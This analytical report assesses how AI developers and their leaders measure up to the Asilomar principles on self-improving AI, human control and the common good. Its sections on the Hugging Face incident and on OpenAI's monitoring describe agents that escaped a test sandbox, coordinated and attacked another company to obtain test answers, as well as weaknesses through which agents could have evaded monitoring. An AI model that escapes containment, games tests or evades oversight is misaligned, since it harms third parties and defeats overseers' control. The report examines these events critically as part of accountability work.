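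In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, because its older set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

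Models did much worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore reward a model automatically for correct ones.

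Statisticians have found the trend more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be 12 hours or 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that equal multiples of task length do not raise difficulty equally. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

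The most serious challenge comes from figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's use in their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these figures with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because METR warns that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and that its human testers know less about the task than a regular employee would. But a factor of 33 is still very large, and it suggests that a model with a 27-hour horizon in METR's tests is far from being able to replace a researcher for 27 hours.

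### Could the gains be rapid?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside a frontier developer rather than performance on test tasks. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

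Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers advance faster, which is a reasonable worry, since publishing better research methods could speed up everyone. METR disclosed that the redactions mattered and listed the kinds of evidence affected. The range is also wide, running from 1.3, which would amount to an ordinary good year, to a value that would be transformative.

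A simple calculation shows why judgment matters so much. Suppose that writing code and running experiments take up 60% of a research project, and deciding what to try and what the results mean takes up 40%. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second alone, the project takes

0.40 + 0.60 / 10 = 0.46

of its former time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project could go no more than 2.5 times as fast. A doubling of progress is therefore possible while AI is still poor at judgment, but a tenfold increase would require AI to take over much of the remaining 40%. METR's results on judgment are some reassurance that this has not happened yet. They are not much of a guarantee, because models are improving at those tasks too.

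Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away, but one uncertain estimate at one company can't establish a date. Principle 22 sets a much lower bar, calling for strict controls on systems that "could" lead to rapid gains. On 25 July Altman told a podcast that we are now "in the singularity", a term for a time when technology improves itself too fast for people to follow. *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) disputes this, and he may have been exaggerating. Even so, a signatory who says this in public can hardly argue that the condition for strict controls has yet to be met. In September OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

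### Thresholds for AI research ability

The developers' safety frameworks treat a model's skill at AI research as a danger in its own right, but they set very different thresholds for it.

| Developer | Threshold | What the developer must do once a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Meet a higher standard of security against theft |
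| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes one-fifth of its 2024 time for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Strengthen security and review safety before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Strengthen security further, with the same safety review |
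| Anthropic, 2025 version | The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or could help fit two years of progress into one | Strengthen security and, at the lower level, explain in writing how it is controlling the risk of misaligned goals |
| xAI | None that an outsider can measure | Keep risk "acceptable" |

OpenAI's High threshold, an assistant with a research engineer's ability, looks close to the "intern" it announced in September, a system that completes several days of skilled research under direction. Yet once a model reaches this threshold, the only added requirement is better security. That helps stop criminals or foreign governments from stealing the model, but it does not control what the model does while OpenAI is using it.

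The halt comes much later. If a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, OpenAI's rule on speed would apply when one took four. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a generation would take ten weeks, so progress would have to accelerate much further before the rule applied. The four-week pace must also last for several months, and in three months OpenAI would have built three new generations before it had to stop. The other half of the test, a superhuman research scientist, could apply sooner, but only if OpenAI recognized that it had built one.

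Google DeepMind's first threshold is more cautious. Doubling the historical rate of progress would probably count as substantial acceleration, and in September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to cover the internal use of such models. These controls are better than security alone. The weakness is that Google decides both whether progress has accelerated enough and whether the review is satisfactory.

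The same doubling would be very close to Anthropic's old threshold of two years of progress in one, though Anthropic's baseline was progress from 2018 to 2024 and METR used a later period. By the time METR made its estimate, Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with regular public reports on risk. Its more recent 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research is closer to what principle 22 seems to call for. The wait is short, but it applies before the model can influence its successors.

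xAI's framework of August 2025 dealt with loss of control mainly through a test of whether Grok was honest, and set no threshold for research ability. The June 2026 version requires only that risk be "acceptable", which outsiders can't test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left what was supposed to be an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on its other customers' models, data or applications.

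OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and brought in outside investigators. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days on site, then wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that the investigators found agents meant to work separately had coordinated to do what none could have done alone. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. It also created more isolated test environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring.

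These agents were not trying to improve themselves, and they had not replicated themselves, since OpenAI had started them all. The incident is still relevant to principle 22 because OpenAI also relies on agents for research. A company that can't keep agents inside a test for two and a half days has little reason to be confident that it could control an automated researcher with access to its best models.

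OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards from the models it was testing. Its framework provides for such tests, but without those safeguards, safety depended almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment and on somebody noticing quickly if that isolation failed, and neither worked well enough.

According to Kahn, evidence also emerged in early September that a different group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This makes the failure easier to understand but does not excuse it, because Principle 22 requires strict controls regardless of what other companies do.

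### Outside tests of OpenAI's monitoring

After the attack, OpenAI let a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spend three weeks testing its monitoring of internal agents as it stood on 21 July. They found several ways an agent could have escaped monitoring. The monitoring also did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the tests began, which was a large gap because a model can learn to cheat during this stage of training.

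OpenAI later said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR had not checked those fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026). By October the company was also monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. This is a substantial improvement and covers the models most likely to cause serious harm.

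OpenAI deserves credit for giving outsiders the access to find these faults and the freedom to publish them. The results also show why principle 22 needs such checks. OpenAI had for years described itself as careful, and nobody outside the company could have known that its monitoring missed entire training runs. Another three weeks of testing could probably show whether the fixes work.

### California's lawsuit

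On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. He accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. The complaint alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment.

The complaint's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, about a third. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and blog posts (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has tested these claims. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly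 reaching a website it should not have visited. But the number allegedly comes from OpenAI, so the company could settle the matter by publishing a short description of each incident.

In a reply quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company points to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and says it will keep working with the attorney general. The reply is fair about what OpenAI did after July, but it doesn't address whether the company should have stopped its tests earlier.

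The fines would hardly matter to OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants responsible, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and to issue binding orders changing its practices. An order could matter far more than a fine because it would let someone outside the company make it stop. A victory for California wouldn't prove that OpenAI broke principle 22, since the court will be applying state law, so the evidence from the trial may be more useful than the judgment.

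### What "strict" should mean

The principles do not define strict controls, but any reasonable definition should include three.

- **Rules in advance.** The developer decides before training or internal use which results would stop the work.
- **Outside verification.** People whom the developer does not control can check whether it follows those rules, and publish what they find.
- **Power to stop.** Somebody can halt a training run or a group of agents quickly, even when the delay is expensive.

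The strict reading of principle 22 requires all three. The lenient one requires at least one, in a form that outsiders can confirm.

Such controls don't forbid anyone to use AI for research. A critic might still object that they would slow down safety research too, because automated researchers could find better ways to align AI, as some people at the AI companies hope. But people can't safely rely on an automated researcher's safety work if they can't tell whether that researcher is trustworthy.

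| Developer | Rules in advance | Outside verification | Power to stop | Finding on principle 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI under Altman | In part | In part, since August 2026 | Yes for training, but too slow with agents | Partly kept |
| Google DeepMind under Hassabis | In part | None known for its research agents | Not publicly tested | Partly kept |
| xAI under Musk | No measurable ones | None known | Unknown | Cannot be judged |

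OpenAI suspended some of its work in August 2026, which shows that it can stop training. Without that suspension and the access it gave METR, a finding better than "broken" would be hard to defend, because OpenAI was pursuing automated research while part of its training went unmonitored. The principle uses the word "must", so a developer can't comply by setting the target first and repairing the controls after an accident.

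Google DeepMind has had no public failure on this scale, and its framework sets out what should happen as AI takes over more of the research. That satisfies the lenient reading, but not the strict one until outsiders can check whether the company follows its framework.

xAI has not published enough to show how far it is automating its own research. If it is doing so in the way OpenAI is, a promise to keep risk "acceptable" would fail even the lenient reading, and Musk would have broken the principle. The uncertainty is xAI's own doing, and it could end it by publishing the kind of figures that OpenAI and Google have released.

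For comparison, Anthropic would also be rated "partly kept". Its 14-day wait and embedded evaluators are steps towards strict controls, but METR could not publish most of its best evidence about how fast Anthropic is automating research.

Altman bears more responsibility than the other two signatories because he announced the dates himself. OpenAI has told the public that it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it has been much less specific about which controls must be working by then and whether it would delay if they were not.

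## Superintelligence for humanity rather than one company or state

Principle 23 allows people to build superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits everyone, not just "one state or organization". Nobody can measure how widely people share an ideal, but outsiders can often find out who controls a project and who could stop its leader. On the lenient reading, a person or body with a duty to the public, rather than to the owners, must be able to overrule the leader. On the strict reading, that person or body must also be independent of the company and answer to more than one country.

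Superintelligence would give great power to whoever controls it, so two other principles matter here. Under principle 17, that power should respect and improve civic processes. Under principle 16, humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI.

### Three projects and who controls them

Three signatories run projects whose stated aim is superintelligence. Google DeepMind, by contrast, aims for AGI, and xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, so principle 23 doesn't yet clearly apply to either.

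| Project | Signatory in charge | Who controls it | Who could overrule the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's directors and safety committee |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Not public | Not public |
| Microsoft's superintelligence team | Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft | Chief executive Satya Nadella and the board |

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company comes from a special "Class N" share, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The Foundation also has a 26% stake, but it could sell all its ordinary shares and keep that control. Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had ceded 74% of its control in the restructuring, but that figure describes ownership.

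OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, calls this the most important of 20 concessions. The coalition also quotes testimony that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, gave at the Musk trial. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that somebody can overrule Altman on a release.

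The main weakness is still the overlap between the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's. In September Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, although the agreements gave OpenAI until late October to name a second. The Foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and would meet the requirement if he stays off the company's board. Until most Foundation directors are independent of the company's board, most of the people who would have to stop Altman will have already approved his plans as company directors.

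The safety committee also consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test on 27 June, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs, so they can't tell whether it had a chance to intervene.

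Legal power may not be enough, even for a well-informed board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Much less is known about Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross left a year later, and Sutskever became chief executive. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that the company has no revenue, keeps its research secret, and has safe superintelligence as its only stated goal. It had raised about $7 billion before July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest and to help it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

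Sutskever sensibly designed the company this way to protect its research from commercial pressure. But because it has no customers and no published research, few outsiders can notice a problem, and Safe Superintelligence does not appear to have published who sits on its board or who could remove Sutskever. The plan to avoid products may also be changing. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company's first product might be near.

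Microsoft could not pursue AGI independently until it renegotiated its contract with OpenAI in October 2025. The next month Suleyman announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that serves people and stays under their control. In September 2026 he published a code of conduct that sets out a clear chain of command and constraints on the company's models (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). He also said that developers should disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties.

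Suleyman is the easiest of the three leaders to stop because Nadella can overrule him at any time. But Nadella and Microsoft's directors answer to shareholders, so they could stop him for being too cautious as easily as for being reckless.

### Democracies, China and "one state"

Several signatories have described AI as a contest between countries. Altman argued in the Washington Post in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, and that there was no third option. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for policies that would keep American-led AI ahead of AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. Hassabis argued more mildly that democracies should lead when he defended the end of Google's weapons ban.

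Such statements don't necessarily conflict with principle 23, because the principle is about who benefits from superintelligence rather than who builds it first. The US military built GPS, and people everywhere use it for free. But until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. A state can therefore share a technology with everyone and still control it, and that control would matter far more with superintelligence than with GPS.

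The conflict arises when national advantage becomes the goal. A useful test is whether a signatory would accept a verified limit on both countries while the United States was ahead. A signatory who wants American leadership for the sake of safety could accept such a limit, but one who wants it for its own sake would not.

Altman's more recent statements do better on this test. In a June 2026 essay quoted in Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*, he and Jakub Pachocki opposed a future in which a few institutions control most of AI's capability and called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. OpenAI published the essay the day it filed to go public, so it had a commercial reason to sound generous. But ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's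 head of global affairs had promised to advocate international approaches for deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Altman added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Hassabis has suggested an international research center for AGI modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This proposal fits the wording of principle 23 best, since no single state or company would own the result. He doesn't appear to have offered to move any of Google DeepMind's work there.

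### Who signed the 2025 call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed it. The table compares five of the 2017 signatories and includes the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023, which called for governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

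| 2017 signatory | Position | Signed 2023 risk statement | Signed 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | No | No |

Altman and Suleyman agreed with the two professors in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, so indifference to the danger can't explain their absence in 2025. Harrison Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, noted the absence of all three company leaders but quoted no reasons from them, and none of them seems to have given any. The organizers may never have asked them.

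Their other statements suggest what they might have answered. Musk told a startup conference in June 2025 that AI was coming whatever he did and he would rather take part than watch. Suleyman told Herrera that "we don't want to create something that we can't control", and Altman proposed limits in a November 2026 essay that would loosen as safety methods improved. Both positions resemble the statement's first condition, except that development would continue in the meantime. Neither Suleyman nor Altman has offered the public anything like the veto in the second condition. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute cited, about 64% of Americans thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was shown to be safe or controllable.

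Declining to sign did not violate principle 23, which permits superintelligence on certain conditions. Signing was also much easier for the professors. Bengio and Russell could carry on with their work as before, whereas Altman would have had to abandon his company's main goal or explain why he was still pursuing it after signing.

### Political spending and demands on critics

Musk has spent far more on politics than any other signatory. He gave more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, then led the new administration's effort to cut federal staff and spending. American law allows such gifts, and many wealthy people make them, but few other donors own a company that the government both regulates as an AI developer and pays as a military supplier.

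Leading the Future is an AI industry super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections. According to The Decoder, it had raised over $100 million by autumn 2025 and accused its opponents of trying to stop American workers from benefiting from the country's lead in innovation. Its main early donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. Brockman's gifts were personal and Andreessen Horowitz is an outside investor, so the donations don't count against Altman or Sutskever.

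Altman bears responsibility for OpenAI's legal demands on its critics. While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit in 2025, the company sent subpoenas, or legal orders to hand over documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* confirms that one of them was the Future of Life Institute, whose principles Altman had signed.

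OpenAI's reason was that Musk might be funding or coordinating its critics. It had better grounds for asking the Future of Life Institute than for asking most of the others, because Musk had been a major donor to the institute. Encode, a nonprofit that had helped draft California's AI transparency law, said it had never received money from him or spoken to him.

The breadth of the demands is harder to defend. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said that OpenAI wanted his communications about the new law with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said that the demand he received also covered journalists. A few questions about money would have been enough to find out whether Musk was paying these groups. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's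 chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest, and that it had not opposed the law.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned the company against becoming a frightening power. His objection is credible because he also accepted that Musk was out to harm OpenAI and thought he might be risking his own career.

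Despite the subpoenas, California passed the law, the attorneys general won their concessions, and several of the groups kept criticizing OpenAI in public. But a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and the expense may deter others from criticizing the company.

### Who decides what to hand over to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how many decisions people should leave to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over some authority to AI. It relied on unnamed sources for these views, but also cited Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI. He had also once suggested that AI systems might lead research projects and give humans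 instructions.

One argument for giving AI more control is that if self-driving cars kill far fewer people than human drivers do, insisting on human control leads to more deaths. Some people extend the same reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention. Critics reply that each transfer of control makes the next one easier, until people have given up control of society without ever deciding to.

Altman sided with the critics, saying "I want people to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. Musk repeated his prediction that people will become like pet Labradors beside superintelligence, though he has backed technology that would connect human brains to computers.

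Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage, and that Suleyman agreed with him.

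Principle 16 does not settle this dispute, because it lets people delegate as much as they like as long as they choose to. Whether a delegation satisfies the principle depends on who makes the choice and whether they can reverse it. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set drug doses. If doctors can change a dose and the hospital can switch the system off, people are still choosing. If the hospital later dismisses everyone who knows how to calculate a dose, it can no longer take the decision back, even though it still has the right to.

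On this test, a developer's conduct counts for more than its chief executive's statements. Altman advocates human agency, yet OpenAI is trying to build an AI researcher that chooses its own research questions. The two are compatible only if people outside the research team can reject the AI's choices. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a decision no human had delegated to them.

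### Must careful builders get there first?

The signatories' best reply is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so humanity is safer if careful people build it first. Altman made this argument to Musk in a 2015 email about founding OpenAI. He thought people almost certainly could not stop AI development, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first.

The argument can be sound, but only if the careful builder has a good chance of winning. Suppose a careless developer working alone would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If a careful one joins the race, both hurry, and the risk becomes 40% if the careless developer wins and 15% if the careful one does. If w is the careful developer's chance of winning, the total risk is

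0.15w + 0.40(1 − w) = 0.40 − 0.25w

The risk is below 30% only when w, the careful developer's chance of winning, is above 0.4. With an even chance, the developer lowers the risk to 27.5%, but with a one-in-five chance and the same intentions, it raises the risk to 35%. A developer that overestimates its own caution or its chance of winning can therefore raise the risk while believing it is lowering it.

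A self-interested builder would make the same argument and join the same race as one trying to benefit humanity. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes leaders who acknowledge that AI could be catastrophic while making it more powerful, which fits either motive. Choices that would help humanity but leave the builder worse off are better evidence of motive.

- **Giving up the race.** A sincere builder would stop if a more careful rival were about to succeed. OpenAI's Charter contains this promise, and the restructuring agreements require the company to follow the Charter. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how it would carry the promise out. A published trigger, with somebody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival had met it, would be strong evidence in Altman's favor.
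- **Accepting a superior.** A sincere builder would want somebody to be able to stop them if they were wrong. Altman's record is mixed, because OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control before agreeing to keep it.
- **Refusing personal control.** In September 2017, eight months after the signing, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk about his demand for control of a new for-profit OpenAI. They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent one person from becoming a dictator through AGI, and objected that his terms would let him become one. They also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

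The 2017 email is the best evidence that any signatory took the idea behind principle 23 seriously when it was inconvenient. By sending it, Sutskever risked losing the support of Musk, OpenAI's most important donor, who left the board a few months later. The email also counts against Musk, who had just endorsed superintelligence for all humanity but was asking for control of a laboratory that might build it. Sutskever now runs a superintelligence company, so the question he put to Musk applies equally to him.

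### Verdicts on principles 16, 17 and 23

| Signatory | Human Control (16) | Common Good (23) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Partly kept | Partly kept |
| Ilya Sutskever | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Partly kept | Cannot be judged |

Altman meets the lenient reading of principle 23 because the OpenAI Foundation has a legal duty to the mission and its committee has delayed models. He falls well short of the strict reading because the Foundation shares most of its directors with the company and answers only to American authorities. On principle 16, people at OpenAI can halt its systems, but in July 2026 they failed to do so in time.

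Safe Superintelligence is responsible for the uncertainty about Sutskever, because it could publish its directors' names and their powers over him without revealing any research. Suleyman's code of conduct formally keeps humans in charge, which satisfies the lenient reading of principle 16, but he doesn't have the authority to give anyone outside Microsoft control over what the company builds.

Principle 17 cannot be used to judge anyone's conduct, because people disagree about what a healthy society is, and campaign donations and subpoenas are both lawful parts of American civic life. OpenAI came closest to subverting a civic process when it demanded its critics' correspondence with legislators, which it did not need for its defense against Musk.

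## Whether signing changed what developers did

A developer can do what a principle requires for unrelated reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for dangerous abilities, but either company might do so to avoid lawsuits or keep its staff. The verdicts on the signatories show how closely their conduct matched the principles, but not whether the principles influenced it.

A promise can affect what a developer does even if the developer breaks it. Suppose competition would have led a developer to cut its safety testing from six months to one week, but its chief executive had signed the principles and felt embarrassed enough to keep a month. The developer would still have cut corners on safety, but the signature would have added about three weeks of testing.

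### Counterfactuals and selection

The effect of signing is the difference between what the developers did and what they would have done if nobody had signed the principles. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind published joint safety research in June 2017, five months after the conference. If the researchers would have worked together anyway, the project was not an effect of signing, however well it fits principle 5.

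Nobody can observe what the signers would have done had they not signed, so the usual substitute is to compare them with similar people who did not sign. That comparison can mislead because the two groups may have differed before anyone signed, which is called a selection effect. For example, Altman, Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI in 2015, as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, more than a year before they signed. If OpenAI later took more care than its rivals, the founders' earlier concern about AI could explain both the care and the signatures.

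Nobody randomly chose which guests at Asilomar could sign the principles, so there is no clean experiment to show whether signing changed what developers did. The best anyone can do is compare developers whose leaders signed with the rest, and look for direct traces of the principles in what people wrote and did.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The most useful scores for this comparison come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition appeared in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains:

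- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders.
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, protection of users' privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** how well a company's published policy identifies and limits risks.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability:** legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
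- **Information sharing:** disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying on safety laws.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about. They judged companies against fixed standards rather than one another, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

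| Developer | Led by a signatory? | Summer 2025 score | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unclear | 2.64 | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.10 | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 1.76 | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | None known | 1.06 | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | None known | 0.62 | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | None known | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
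| xAI | Yes | 1.23 | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | None known | 0.37 | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | None known | – | – | F (0.33) |

The summer 2025 scores are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In the first edition, in late 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies D+ or lower, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In the winter 2025 edition, the institute described "two clusters", as quoted by The American Bazaar, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the other five companies. This split does not match who signed the principles, since xAI, whose founder Elon Musk signed them, was in the lower cluster.

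The worst grades in 2026 were in existential safety, the domain closest to principles 21 to 23. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies, including xAI, failed.

### What the difference in scores proves

The three signatory-led developers average

(2.28 + 2.01 + 0.65) / 3 = 1.65

and the other six average

(2.66 + 1.32 + 0.88 + 0.87 + 0.47 + 0.33) / 6 = 1.09

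The signatory-led developers score 0.56 points higher, a little over half a letter grade. But the gap between OpenAI and xAI, both led by signatories, is 1.63 points, almost three times as large.

Chance could easily have produced this lead. If signing has no connection with the scores, any three of the nine companies are equally likely to be the ones whose leaders signed. There are 84 ways to choose three companies from nine, and in 17 of them, about one in five, the three average at least 1.65. Even if the signatory-led developers had taken the top three places, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 84, which is suggestive but hardly conclusive for nine companies.

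The result also depends heavily on Anthropic, because nobody has established whether Dario Amodei signed.

| Treatment of Anthropic | Signatory-led average | Other average | Lead | Probability of at least this lead by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not led by a signatory | 1.65 | 1.09 | 0.56 | 17 in 84 (20%) |
| Left out | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 4 in 56 (7%) |
| Led by a signatory | 1.90 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 4 in 126 (3%) |

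Many researchers call a result statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard, whether the index shows any significant difference depends on one uncertain signature, so the finding is too fragile to be persuasive.

Even a statistically significant result would not remove the selection effect, because the count only estimates how often chance would favor the signatory-led developers. Four of the six other developers are Chinese or French, and they differ from OpenAI and Google in the laws they operate under, their money and the pressure they face from journalists and staff. Among the American-owned developers, the three led by signatories average 1.65, while Anthropic and Meta average 1.99. If Anthropic's leaders did not sign, the signatories' lead comes entirely from including the Chinese and French companies in the comparison.

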